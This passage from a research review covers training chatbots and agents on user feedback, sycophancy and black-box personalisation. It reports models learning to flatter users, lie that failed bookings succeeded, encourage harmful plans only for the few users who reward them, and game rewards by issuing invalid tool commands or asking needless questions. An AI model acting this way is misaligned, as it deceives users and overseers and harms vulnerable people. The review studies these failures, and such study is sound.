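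Training on real conversations produced small gains. After training on 14,000 of them, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. A smaller model gained eight points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost about one on difficult mathematics and coding. The method can only reinforce what a model already does when someone objects, so it changes the model's defaults more than its abilities.

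*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that learn while people use them. A separate model scores each user reply as good, bad or neutral, and extracts a written hint if the reply contains a real correction. In simulations, the agent matched a user's preferences after about ten sessions.

### Misread replies and misplaced complaints

All these methods depend on a program that recognises feedback, and early attempts were poor. When Liu and colleagues gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, it found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback. Peng and colleagues used a later model and found few mistakes in the 200 classifications they inspected, so recognition may be improving.

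A model can interpret a user's feedback correctly and still learn something it shouldn't. *UPSHIFT* (2026) states the usual assumption that after a user gives feedback, the next answer will on average satisfy that user more. This allows for misunderstandings and changes of mind, but it concerns only satisfaction, and some users are satisfied by things a model shouldn't do. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random requests. Some of the praise came from users who had got the model to break its own rules and wanted to encourage it.

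Peng and colleagues found the reverse case, in which users complained about correct refusals. They trained a reward model on 186,000 real user reactions, without any preference pairs, and it did about as well as conventional reward models on several benchmarks. They corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, where the complaint was unjustified. The correction raised the model's accuracy on requests that a chatbot should refuse from 29% to 90%. It also lowered accuracy on harmless requests, where helping was the right choice, from 97% to 72%, though they don't stress this drop. Changing a few hundred labels shifted the boundary between helping and refusing, and someone had to decide where that boundary should be.

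### Whether evaluations detect the gain

Liu and colleagues ran the experiment that did most to make researchers doubt user feedback. From chat logs, they collected answers that users had complained about, and they had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write two sets of replacements. It wrote one set from the original request alone and the other from the request and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one set or the other.

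On MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, using the complaints helped in three of four comparisons. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 out of 10 after training on replacements that used the complaint and 6.38 after training on those that didn't. On the longer, more complex requests in WildBench, using the complaints always led to lower scores than leaving them out. Vicuna fell from 26.0 before training to 23.4 with complaints, but rose to 28.0 without them. Mistral improved a lot even with complaints, but it scored 31.8 with them and 51.7 without.

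Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. This is plausible, and the training method seems to matter too. DRIFT, which contrasts good answers with bad ones instead of only imitating good ones, did better on the same benchmark.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so they tested such a judge on questions where the revision with feedback had fixed the issue and the revision without it had not, so the fixed answer should have won. On real conversations, the judge preferred the fixed answer in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. It could also declare a tie, so it did not necessarily choose the unfixed answer in the remaining cases. But across all the large model's revisions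 of damaged answers, it chose the revision without feedback more often than the one with it (38% against 27%).

This seems to be partly because a model struggles to judge errors it couldn't have found. When the large model was the judge, it picked the right answer 88% of the time for flaws it could repair alone and 72% of the time for flaws it could repair only with help. Judges also tended to favor changes of style, which were more common in revisions made without feedback. If this explanation is right, developers who rely on such judges will miss the value of feedback on the errors where it helps most.

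Liu and colleagues' figures give this explanation some support. A reward model compared the two sets of replacement answers for LMSYS conversations. It preferred the answers that used the complaint only 19% of the time when it wasn't shown the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. Without the complaint, a judge has little basis for rewarding an answer that addresses it. But 48% is still no better than even, so biased evaluation can't explain all of the disappointing result. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to carry over to training, but they only revised single answers and didn't train a model, so this remains untested.

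### Learning every night

Tasks with a known outcome allow a cleaner test, because nobody has to ask a model whether the learner improved. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) used such tasks and followed the learning for much longer than the other studies. The learner, Qwen3 0.6B, is small enough for a phone and worked as a shopping assistant in a simulated online shop. Each day it handled 30 requests, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. At night, a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the program trained a small add-on to the model on those attempts and on lessons from recent nights. Regular exams on 50 unseen requests measured progress on a scale from 0 to 100. Kongsilp calls each run a life and completed 127 of them, the longest lasting a year.

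The lives differed mainly in the judge:

| Judge | What decides whether an attempt becomes a lesson | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | A fixed rule that never misreads the user | 41.6 |
| Self | The learner's reflection on its own attempt | 27.0 |
| Self with user | The same reflection, with the user's words included | 23.1 |
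| Separate reader | A second, unchanging model that sees the request and the reaction but not the result | 39.7, 22.5 and 45.1 for three successive versions |

Without any training, the average was 14.2. The three versions of the separate reader come from later experiments, and the second and third were tested with a more realistic user, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the others.

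A learner that judged its own performance improved at first and then got worse. Its average score was 55 after a week, close to the level reached with the true outcome, but it lost half of that in the next week. Giving it the user's words didn't prevent the decline. Five such runs that lasted a year finished at an average of 5, and three of them scored zero. The only year-long run that learned from true outcomes finished at 61.

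#### Polite thanks

The second version of the separate reader dealt with users who behaved more like people. Some were vague, and some gave up politely. One shopper asked for loafers and the assistant bought nothing, but the shopper still left with the words "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave this the top score with 92% confidence, so the failed attempt became a lesson. Three of the five lives learned from one to three such failures on the first night. They had in effect learned to stop buying things. By the next day their scores had dropped to between 0 and 3, and the scores never recovered.

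Kongsilp's third version first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict on the result, then whether the verdict was favourable. This cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups mistaken for success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of the five lives now reached 53 to 60 by day 14, close to the 63 reached by lives that learned from the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after a single failure for which the user had thanked it.

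However, the cautious reader accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome was used, and the scores of the four healthy lives slowly fell. By day 60 they were between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of the lessons were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why. Lives in an earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer lessons. Running a life with true outcomes but only two lessons a day would help to show whether the shortage was to blame. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes a possible remedy, in which an agent gets one simulated reaction per task but can keep practising the task in its free time. The user doesn't react to the extra attempts, so something else still has to judge them.

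Across 97 two-week lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of -0.81, where -1 is a perfect inverse ordering). The correlation is partly circular, as Kongsilp acknowledges, because a learner that has collapsed produces only failures. The first night is better evidence because every life began at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven finished with a score of 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and it had never accepted a lesson.

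The models were very small, and every user was simulated. Kongsilp designed the shopper, and built the third reader after seeing why the second had failed. The skill was also narrow, since most of the improvement was learning to complete a purchase. A larger model might judge its own performance more accurately, and real customers may be more or less polite than the simulated ones. The experiments show how a few wrong lessons can ruin continual learning, but not how often this would happen to a commercial chatbot.

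### When the user cannot see the outcome

The simulated shopper always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment removed that knowledge by using a customer-service benchmark, in which an agent changes bookings and orders for a simulated customer. Success depends on the final state of a database that the customer can't see, so customers often sincerely thanked the agent after it had used the wrong payment method or missed a detail. The reader classified their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures.

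Weak agents are especially likely to learn from approved failures. In retail tasks before any training, the reader detected approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures. At those rates, an agent that succeeds at 18 of 100 tasks collects nine approved successes and about five approved failures. An agent that succeeds at only five collects two or three approved successes and almost six approved failures, so most of the approved attempts it learns from are failures. In airline tasks, approval was more common after failures (30%) than after successes (6%). Some of those tasks called for a refusal, and users presumably seldom thanked the agent for refusing.

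After 30 days of this, the larger of the two agents, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 4% of exam tasks, down from 23%. Agents that learned from true outcomes also declined, from 23% to 13%, apparently because three-quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks and their other skills suffered. With three runs in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% isn't statistically significant. The difference was much clearer on the airline tasks alone, where the agents that learned from true outcomes completed 35% and the others 2%.

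Kongsilp concludes that a verdict is worth learning from only where the user could check the result. This is a condition on the first premise, because no reader, however good, can extract knowledge from a verdict that the user never had. The condition matters less for preferences, since someone who asked for a shorter answer can see whether they got one. Someone who asked about a drug's side effects usually can't tell whether the answer is true.

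Research with real people supports the same conclusion. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a gardening, mathematical or medical question, sometimes with a confidence label or sources. These additions slightly affected how people rated the answer, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Ratings given when people first read an answer, which is when most chatbots ask for a thumbs-up, therefore partly measure how the answer is presented.

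Some research on deployed agents doesn't distinguish between customers' confirmations and automatic checks. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents learn after each task whether they succeeded, and the paper compares this signal to a customer confirming that a problem is solved or to a later automatic check. It deliberately leaves noise aside, but in Kongsilp's experiment the customers' confirmations were mostly wrong, while the database check was right. Where customers can't see the result, Kongsilp recommends adding signals that a program can verify. Another suggestion is to learn from later events, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking, which arrive late but don't depend on whether the customer is polite.

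## When training on approval makes a system please instead of help

Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked an agent that had used the wrong payment method, and the agent learned from their thanks by accident. A developer can also make approval a goal deliberately, by rewarding a model for every thumbs-up. Training then favours any answer that earns a thumbs-up, including ones that please people without helping them. This is called reward hacking, and in chatbots it usually takes the form of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

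*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why people may approve of chatbot behavior that doesn't benefit them: they like answers that confirm their views, they rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and they can't see everything a chatbot does on their behalf. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds that an answer can change what a person expects to happen. For example, a shopper who is wrongly told that a television has 8K resolution will be happy with the answer until the television arrives.

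### How a small bias in the reward becomes a habit

Developers usually train on several rewards at once. Suppose that the total is

total reward = main reward + w × user approval

where the main reward estimates how accurate and helpful a reply is, and w is the weight on approval. In an invented example, someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. A candid reply earns a main reward of 1.0 and approval of 0.3. A flattering reply earns 0.6 and 0.9. Flattery therefore costs 0.4 of main reward and gains 0.6 of approval, so it wins once w passes 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

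The outcome also depends on how hard the developer trains. Training normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and a constant β sets its strength. If the original model wrote each kind of reply half the time, the best balance of reward and penalty gives

share of flattering replies = 1/(1 + e^(-(F - C)/β))

where F and C are the total rewards of the flattering and candid replies.

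| Weight w | Candid total | Flattering total | Flattering share, light training (β = 0.1) | Flattering share, heavy training (β = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 40% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 1.21 | 1.23 | 55% | 88% |
| 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 88% | 100% |

Moving the weight from 0.6 to 0.7 barely changes the totals. After light training, this change makes the model somewhat more flattering, but after heavy training it turns a mostly candid model into a mostly flattering one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier research often left unclear whether sycophancy grew because of the learned reward, the training algorithm or both. In this example both matter, since the reward determines which reply the model gives more often and the strength of training determines how much more often.

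### Whether people rate flattery higher

The example assumes that people approve of flattery, and recent experiments mostly support this. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 chatbot models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

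Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. They also became more convinced that they had been right (by 25% in the live chats and up to 62% in the imagined disputes) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by 10% to 28%). When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

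The live chats are closer to real use, but nobody knew who was at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel surer. Cheng and colleagues also left out a neutral reply because they found that people often read neutral replies as support. The percentages therefore measure the difference between the effects of taking someone's side and opposing them. A warm, human-sounding style made no difference to people's judgments of the dispute, which suggests that making the chatbot sound colder wouldn't fix the problem.

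In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy first but stay respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the ordinary version had no special instructions. On a test in which a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary version with 60% and the strongly sycophantic version with 9%. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with these chatbots, they rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They rated it 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the ordinary version.

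The two sycophantic versions didn't score significantly higher than the ordinary one. If that holds elsewhere, people mark a model down for candour more than they mark it up for extra flattery, at least when the model is already agreeable. Naveed and Fain detected no difference in how often people changed their opinions, or in the quality of emails that another 198 people revised with the chatbots' advice. They acknowledge that their instructions may have changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to agree, and that they measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks.

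Many people prefer a chatbot that doesn't flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices working on technical problems felt they improved more with a less sycophantic chatbot. However, one participant, who believed a machine-learning model couldn't be overfitting because it used only six features, marked the chatbot as unreliable because it disagreed. Training on that rating would discourage the kind of correction a novice needs.

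Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A classifier flagged conversations in which the chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, and did the same when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They gave a thumbs-up less often than average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, often with signs of regret. The data can't show how the same people would have rated a different answer, but they suggest that approval falls only when people notice the harm.

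### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains each update on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to how the model used memory.

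Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company came to believe that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The invented example shows how a flattering reply could win without anyone raising the weight on approval. With approval weighted at 0.6, the candid reply scores higher. If other changes reduce the weight of the main reward from 1 to 0.8, the flattering reply scores higher, at 1.02 to the candid reply's 0.98.

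Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests and A/B test generally looked good. The A/B test gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the users who had tried it liked it.

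That A/B test was a poor check on this change. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the new reward signal also came from thumbs ratings. If people approve of flattery, a model trained to win their approval should do well in a test that measures approval.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to the company, the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see the problem from internal signals and user feedback. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

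OpenAI then committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, argues that the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers.

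This seems right, though a vague feeling that something is off is hard to act on, and a company that blocked every release over one would release very little. The cause of the sycophancy is also less certain than many retellings suggest. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and named several changes that may have contributed. Its account doesn't describe testing a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal mattered.

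### When only a few users reward harm

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on approval alone to isolate its effect. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had another language model play the users and rate the replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated ones, then repeated the process. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only separate good and bad examples, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings better than methods that require paired comparisons.

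The chatbot worked in four settings. In one, it tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In therapy-style chats, it learned to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. In the other two settings, it learned to play down the risks when someone asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree with extreme political views.

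In those runs, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

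A simple calculation shows why training produces such a strategy. Suppose each of 100 users gives +1 for a reply they like and -1 for one they don't, and that 98 like only good advice while two like only harmful encouragement. Giving everyone good advice scores 98 - 2 = 96, and giving everyone harmful encouragement scores -96. Giving harmful encouragement only to the two who like it, and good advice to the rest, scores 100. The system can get 96 of those points without harming anyone, but further training pushes it towards the last four. A random check of conversations would still find good advice 98% of the time.

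Standard tests also missed the problem. When such users made up 2% of those in training, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. When Williams and colleagues had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful advice in that reasoning as good for the user. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

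The experiment's obvious weakness is that the researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions and chose settings where they expected trouble. It shows what training can find if such users exist, but gives little evidence of how common they are. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations, and most vulnerable people presumably don't reward advice that harms them. But Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading when they reduced the share of such users below 2%. Feeds that rank posts by engagement learn from similar signals.

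Some people also give feedback in bad faith, praising harmful answers or marking down good ones to change how a system treats everyone. This is hard to filter out because a click looks the same whatever the motive. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions. A safety filter on the feedback brought only marginal improvement, and the researchers kept the hostile examples in the data and relied on a separate safety reward to counter them.

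### Learning from programmers at Cursor

Programming should be a more favourable case for learning from approval, because a programmer who accepts bad code often finds out soon. Cursor, the code editor, has trained two models this way. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

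0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25

so the model gains by making suggestions only when that chance is above 25%. A reward for acceptances alone would encourage constant suggestions, since a rejection would cost nothing.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, with 49 unwanted interruptions instead of 70. Having fewer interruptions is a real benefit, and approval measured it well because programmers could judge each suggestion on the spot.

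Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and tests it. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the first two measures are close to what the training rewards, so the results don't establish that the code improved in ways users hadn't noticed.

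Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards during training. Cursor initially discarded any attempt in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

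Jackson and colleagues accept that learning from live use creates more opportunities for reward hacking, but they argue that it also makes hacking less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and won't tolerate cheating, so each attempted hack alerts developers to a problem.

Their own two examples only partly support this argument. Users' annoyance at the broken commands couldn't affect the reward, because Cursor had thrown those attempts away. Cursor's staff spotted the needless questions on a chart of how often Composer edited code. GPT-4o is a harder case for the argument. The real users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the update, and the company based its decision to release it on their approval. User feedback helped expose the problem that weekend, but by then the roll-out was complete.

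Jackson and colleagues' claim depends on the reward truly capturing what users want. Feedback on code comes closer to meeting this condition than feedback on personal advice. A program that doesn't run annoys its user within minutes, but someone told that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault may never learn otherwise. *Who's in Charge?* flagged fewer than 1% of Claude conversations about software development, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. Even in programming, an edit that introduces a security flaw can stay in the code for years and count as one the user kept.

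### Asking people after the outcome

One remedy is to collect ratings after people have seen the outcome. Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop, where a chatbot advised a simulated customer who had a firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see which products met it. In ordinary training, the customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In hindsight simulation, the customer found out whether the purchase met the requirement before rating the conversation. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value of the purchases fell, and the chatbot began to claim features the products didn't have.

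Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the two trained chatbots. Real value was -1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid.

| Training | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Real value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | -0.16 | 0.64 |
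| Ratings in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. A developer who asked for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate for this to work. The simulator isn't given the chatbot's statements, so a false claim about 8K resolution doesn't give the simulated television 8K resolution. Mistakes in the simulation make the reward less precise, but they don't reward lying. The method is easy to try in a shop, though, because a product either meets the requirement or doesn't, and simulating how advice will affect a marriage is much harder.

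Feedback can be out of date by the time real outcomes are known. Cursor updates Composer quickly partly because reactions to an old version are less useful for training a new one. At one update every five hours, a complaint made after 30 days could be about a model that Cursor has since replaced 144 times. Waiting also doesn't help people who never discover the mistake, such as the Claude users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and still gave good ratings.

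### Limiting the weight of approval

Developers can also keep approval from dominating the total reward. The best evidence on this comes from Han and colleagues, who tested different weights for approval with live users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, a reaction that users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on this prediction, with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They tested each version on at least a million prompts.

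| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | -4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | -16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often gave a heart as they ended a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

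The lower weight clearly did less damage, but it still reduced helpfulness somewhat. Its benefit is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from less than 1% to about 19%. No weight is safe for every question. In the business-plan example, flattery scored higher once the weight exceeded the loss in main reward divided by the gain in approval, 0.4/0.6. If the main reward penalised flattery by only 0.1, that threshold would fall to 1/6.

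Han and colleagues suggest that future work follow a firmer rule and pursue hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high. In the example, a minimum main reward of 0.8 would exclude the flattering reply whatever the weight on approval. This works only if the main reward scores flattery lower, and it may not. *Who's in Charge?* tested a standard reward model on 360 prompts that invited a chatbot to take over someone's judgment. Picking the replies this model scored highest did not reduce the share that took over the person's judgment, and did not raise it much.

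### Checks that can stop a release

Because of these gaps, developers also need tests that don't depend on approval and can block a new version. A model can learn to get around a test that is used in training. Williams and colleagues tried using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, which the second model was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the data, did little to change the behaviour in the therapy chats but improved benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. If developers use a test only to approve or reject a finished version, the model has less opportunity to learn to exploit it, although repeated attempts to pass the same test would gradually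 weaken it.

The test must also cover more than one kind of sycophancy, because a chatbot that sticks to correct answers may still adjust its feedback to please users. In Naveed and Fain's benchmarks, the ordinary chatbot was far better than the strongly sycophantic one at sticking to correct answers. Yet when users said that they really liked a piece of work, the ordinary chatbot gave it warmer feedback in 95% of comparisons, excluding ties, compared with 90% for the strongly sycophantic one.

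Williams and colleagues recommend closely inspecting suspicious replies to the kinds of prompts used in training, since general benchmarks may not include the few users or situations where the behaviour appears. This takes time, which is scarce when a company releases a version every five hours. It also requires someone with the authority to act on the findings. OpenAI's testers had noticed that the April update felt wrong, but the company had no sycophancy test to confirm it and no rule for stopping the release because of their concerns.

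## Black-box personalisation: how it works and the case for it

OpenAI's April update changed ChatGPT for all its users at once. Many systems also personalise, which means they learn about each user separately. A film service may move thrillers up one viewer's home page because she finished three of them, without changing other people's pages. Personalisation is black-box when the system doesn't show the user what it learned about her or how it changed as a result.

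Customisation differs from black-box personalisation because the user sets an option, such as hiding horror films, and so knows what changed. A general model update also differs because it reaches everyone, even if the developer trained it on individual users' ratings. The definition concerns what the user can see, so it covers simple models as well as large neural networks. It also covers systems that learn from explicit feedback. A viewer who clicks thumbs-down knows that she clicked, but she doesn't know whether the service now predicts that she dislikes the film, its lead actor or subtitles. A chatbot that lets people read its stored memories of them falls partly outside the definition.

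### One update, step by step

What a system has stored or inferred about a particular user is its user model. In many recommenders this is a vector, meaning a list of numbers. Each film has a vector of the same length, and the service predicts a viewer's interest by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If the viewer's vector is (0.5, 0.1) and the film's is (0.8, 0.2), then

predicted interest = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42

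She watches the film to the end, which the service records as 1, so the prediction was 0.58 too low. The training algorithm corrects her vector by a fraction of that error. The fraction is called the learning rate, and here it is 0.1:

new user vector = (0.5, 0.1) + 0.1 × 0.58 × (0.8, 0.2) ≈ (0.546, 0.112)

Her predicted interest in this film rises to about 0.46, and it also rises for films with similar vectors. If she had stopped watching after five minutes and the service had recorded a 0, the error would have been -0.42 and her vector would have moved the other way. The algorithm usually adjusts the film's vector in the same step, so her viewing slightly alters the predictions for other people.

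The change is exact, and an engineer could print it out for her, but she would learn nothing from it. Nobody gave the two numbers a meaning, and the algorithm arrived at them because they predicted past viewing well. If it had swapped the first and second numbers in every vector, (0.1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) would still give 0.42, and every recommendation would stay the same. Someone might notice that films with a high first number tend to be romantic comedies, but that would be a guess, and real vectors have many more numbers to interpret.

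This method is called matrix factorisation, and Netflix relied on it about ten years ago. Newer recommenders often predict several actions at once. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. Its recommender predicts how long a person will watch each video and whether they will like or share it, then combines the predictions using weights that reflect the company's business goals. Users normally don't see their vectors or the weights.

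### What users gain from it

Black-box personalisation is attractive because users don't have to do anything. A typical user of that platform gets about 400 videos a day and watches 120 of them for at least five seconds. Each video fills the screen, so even a quick swipe is a reaction to something the person saw. The recommender therefore gets hundreds of pieces of evidence a day from someone who never rates anything. This volume is also a reason to keep the updates out of sight. If the app explained each one in a sentence that took five seconds to read, users would spend over half an hour a day reading explanations.

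Some automatic selection is also hard to avoid. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, people write about 400 million posts a day on Twitter (now X), and each user reads a few hundred.

Learning from behaviour can also pick up tastes that people can't put into words. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, note that standard descriptions of films, such as cast and genre, have predicted demand rather poorly. They instead had a model learn the characteristics of about 7,000 Netflix titles from the viewing of two million American users. They then used the model to estimate how much people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender:

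| Recommender | Estimated engagement (current system = 100) |
|---|---|
| Current system | 100 |
| Matrix factorisation | 96 |
| The most popular titles for everyone | 88 |
| Random titles | 84 |

Personalisation adds 12 points here, eight of which the decade-old method would deliver. The current system also spreads viewing over a wider range of titles than matrix factorisation or popularity ranking would. The benefit comes largely from showing titles to the right people. Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely people were to watch a title recommended to them with how likely an average user was to watch it without a recommendation. About half of the difference (51.3%) arose because the chosen viewers were already more inclined to watch the title. Another 41.9% arose because a recommendation had a larger effect on them than on other people, and only 6.8% came from the effect that showing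 a title has on anyone.

These are estimates from a model, although its predictions of how viewers switch between titles matched a randomised experiment well (a correlation of 0.86). All the researchers worked at Netflix except one, who was a paid contractor. They measured viewing rather than satisfaction, and make no precise claim about how much users benefit. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) attributes 80% of Netflix viewing hours to recommendations, a share that appears to come from a 2015 paper. That figure is an even weaker measure of the benefit, since people would have found some of those titles anyway.

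### Delegation and its conditions

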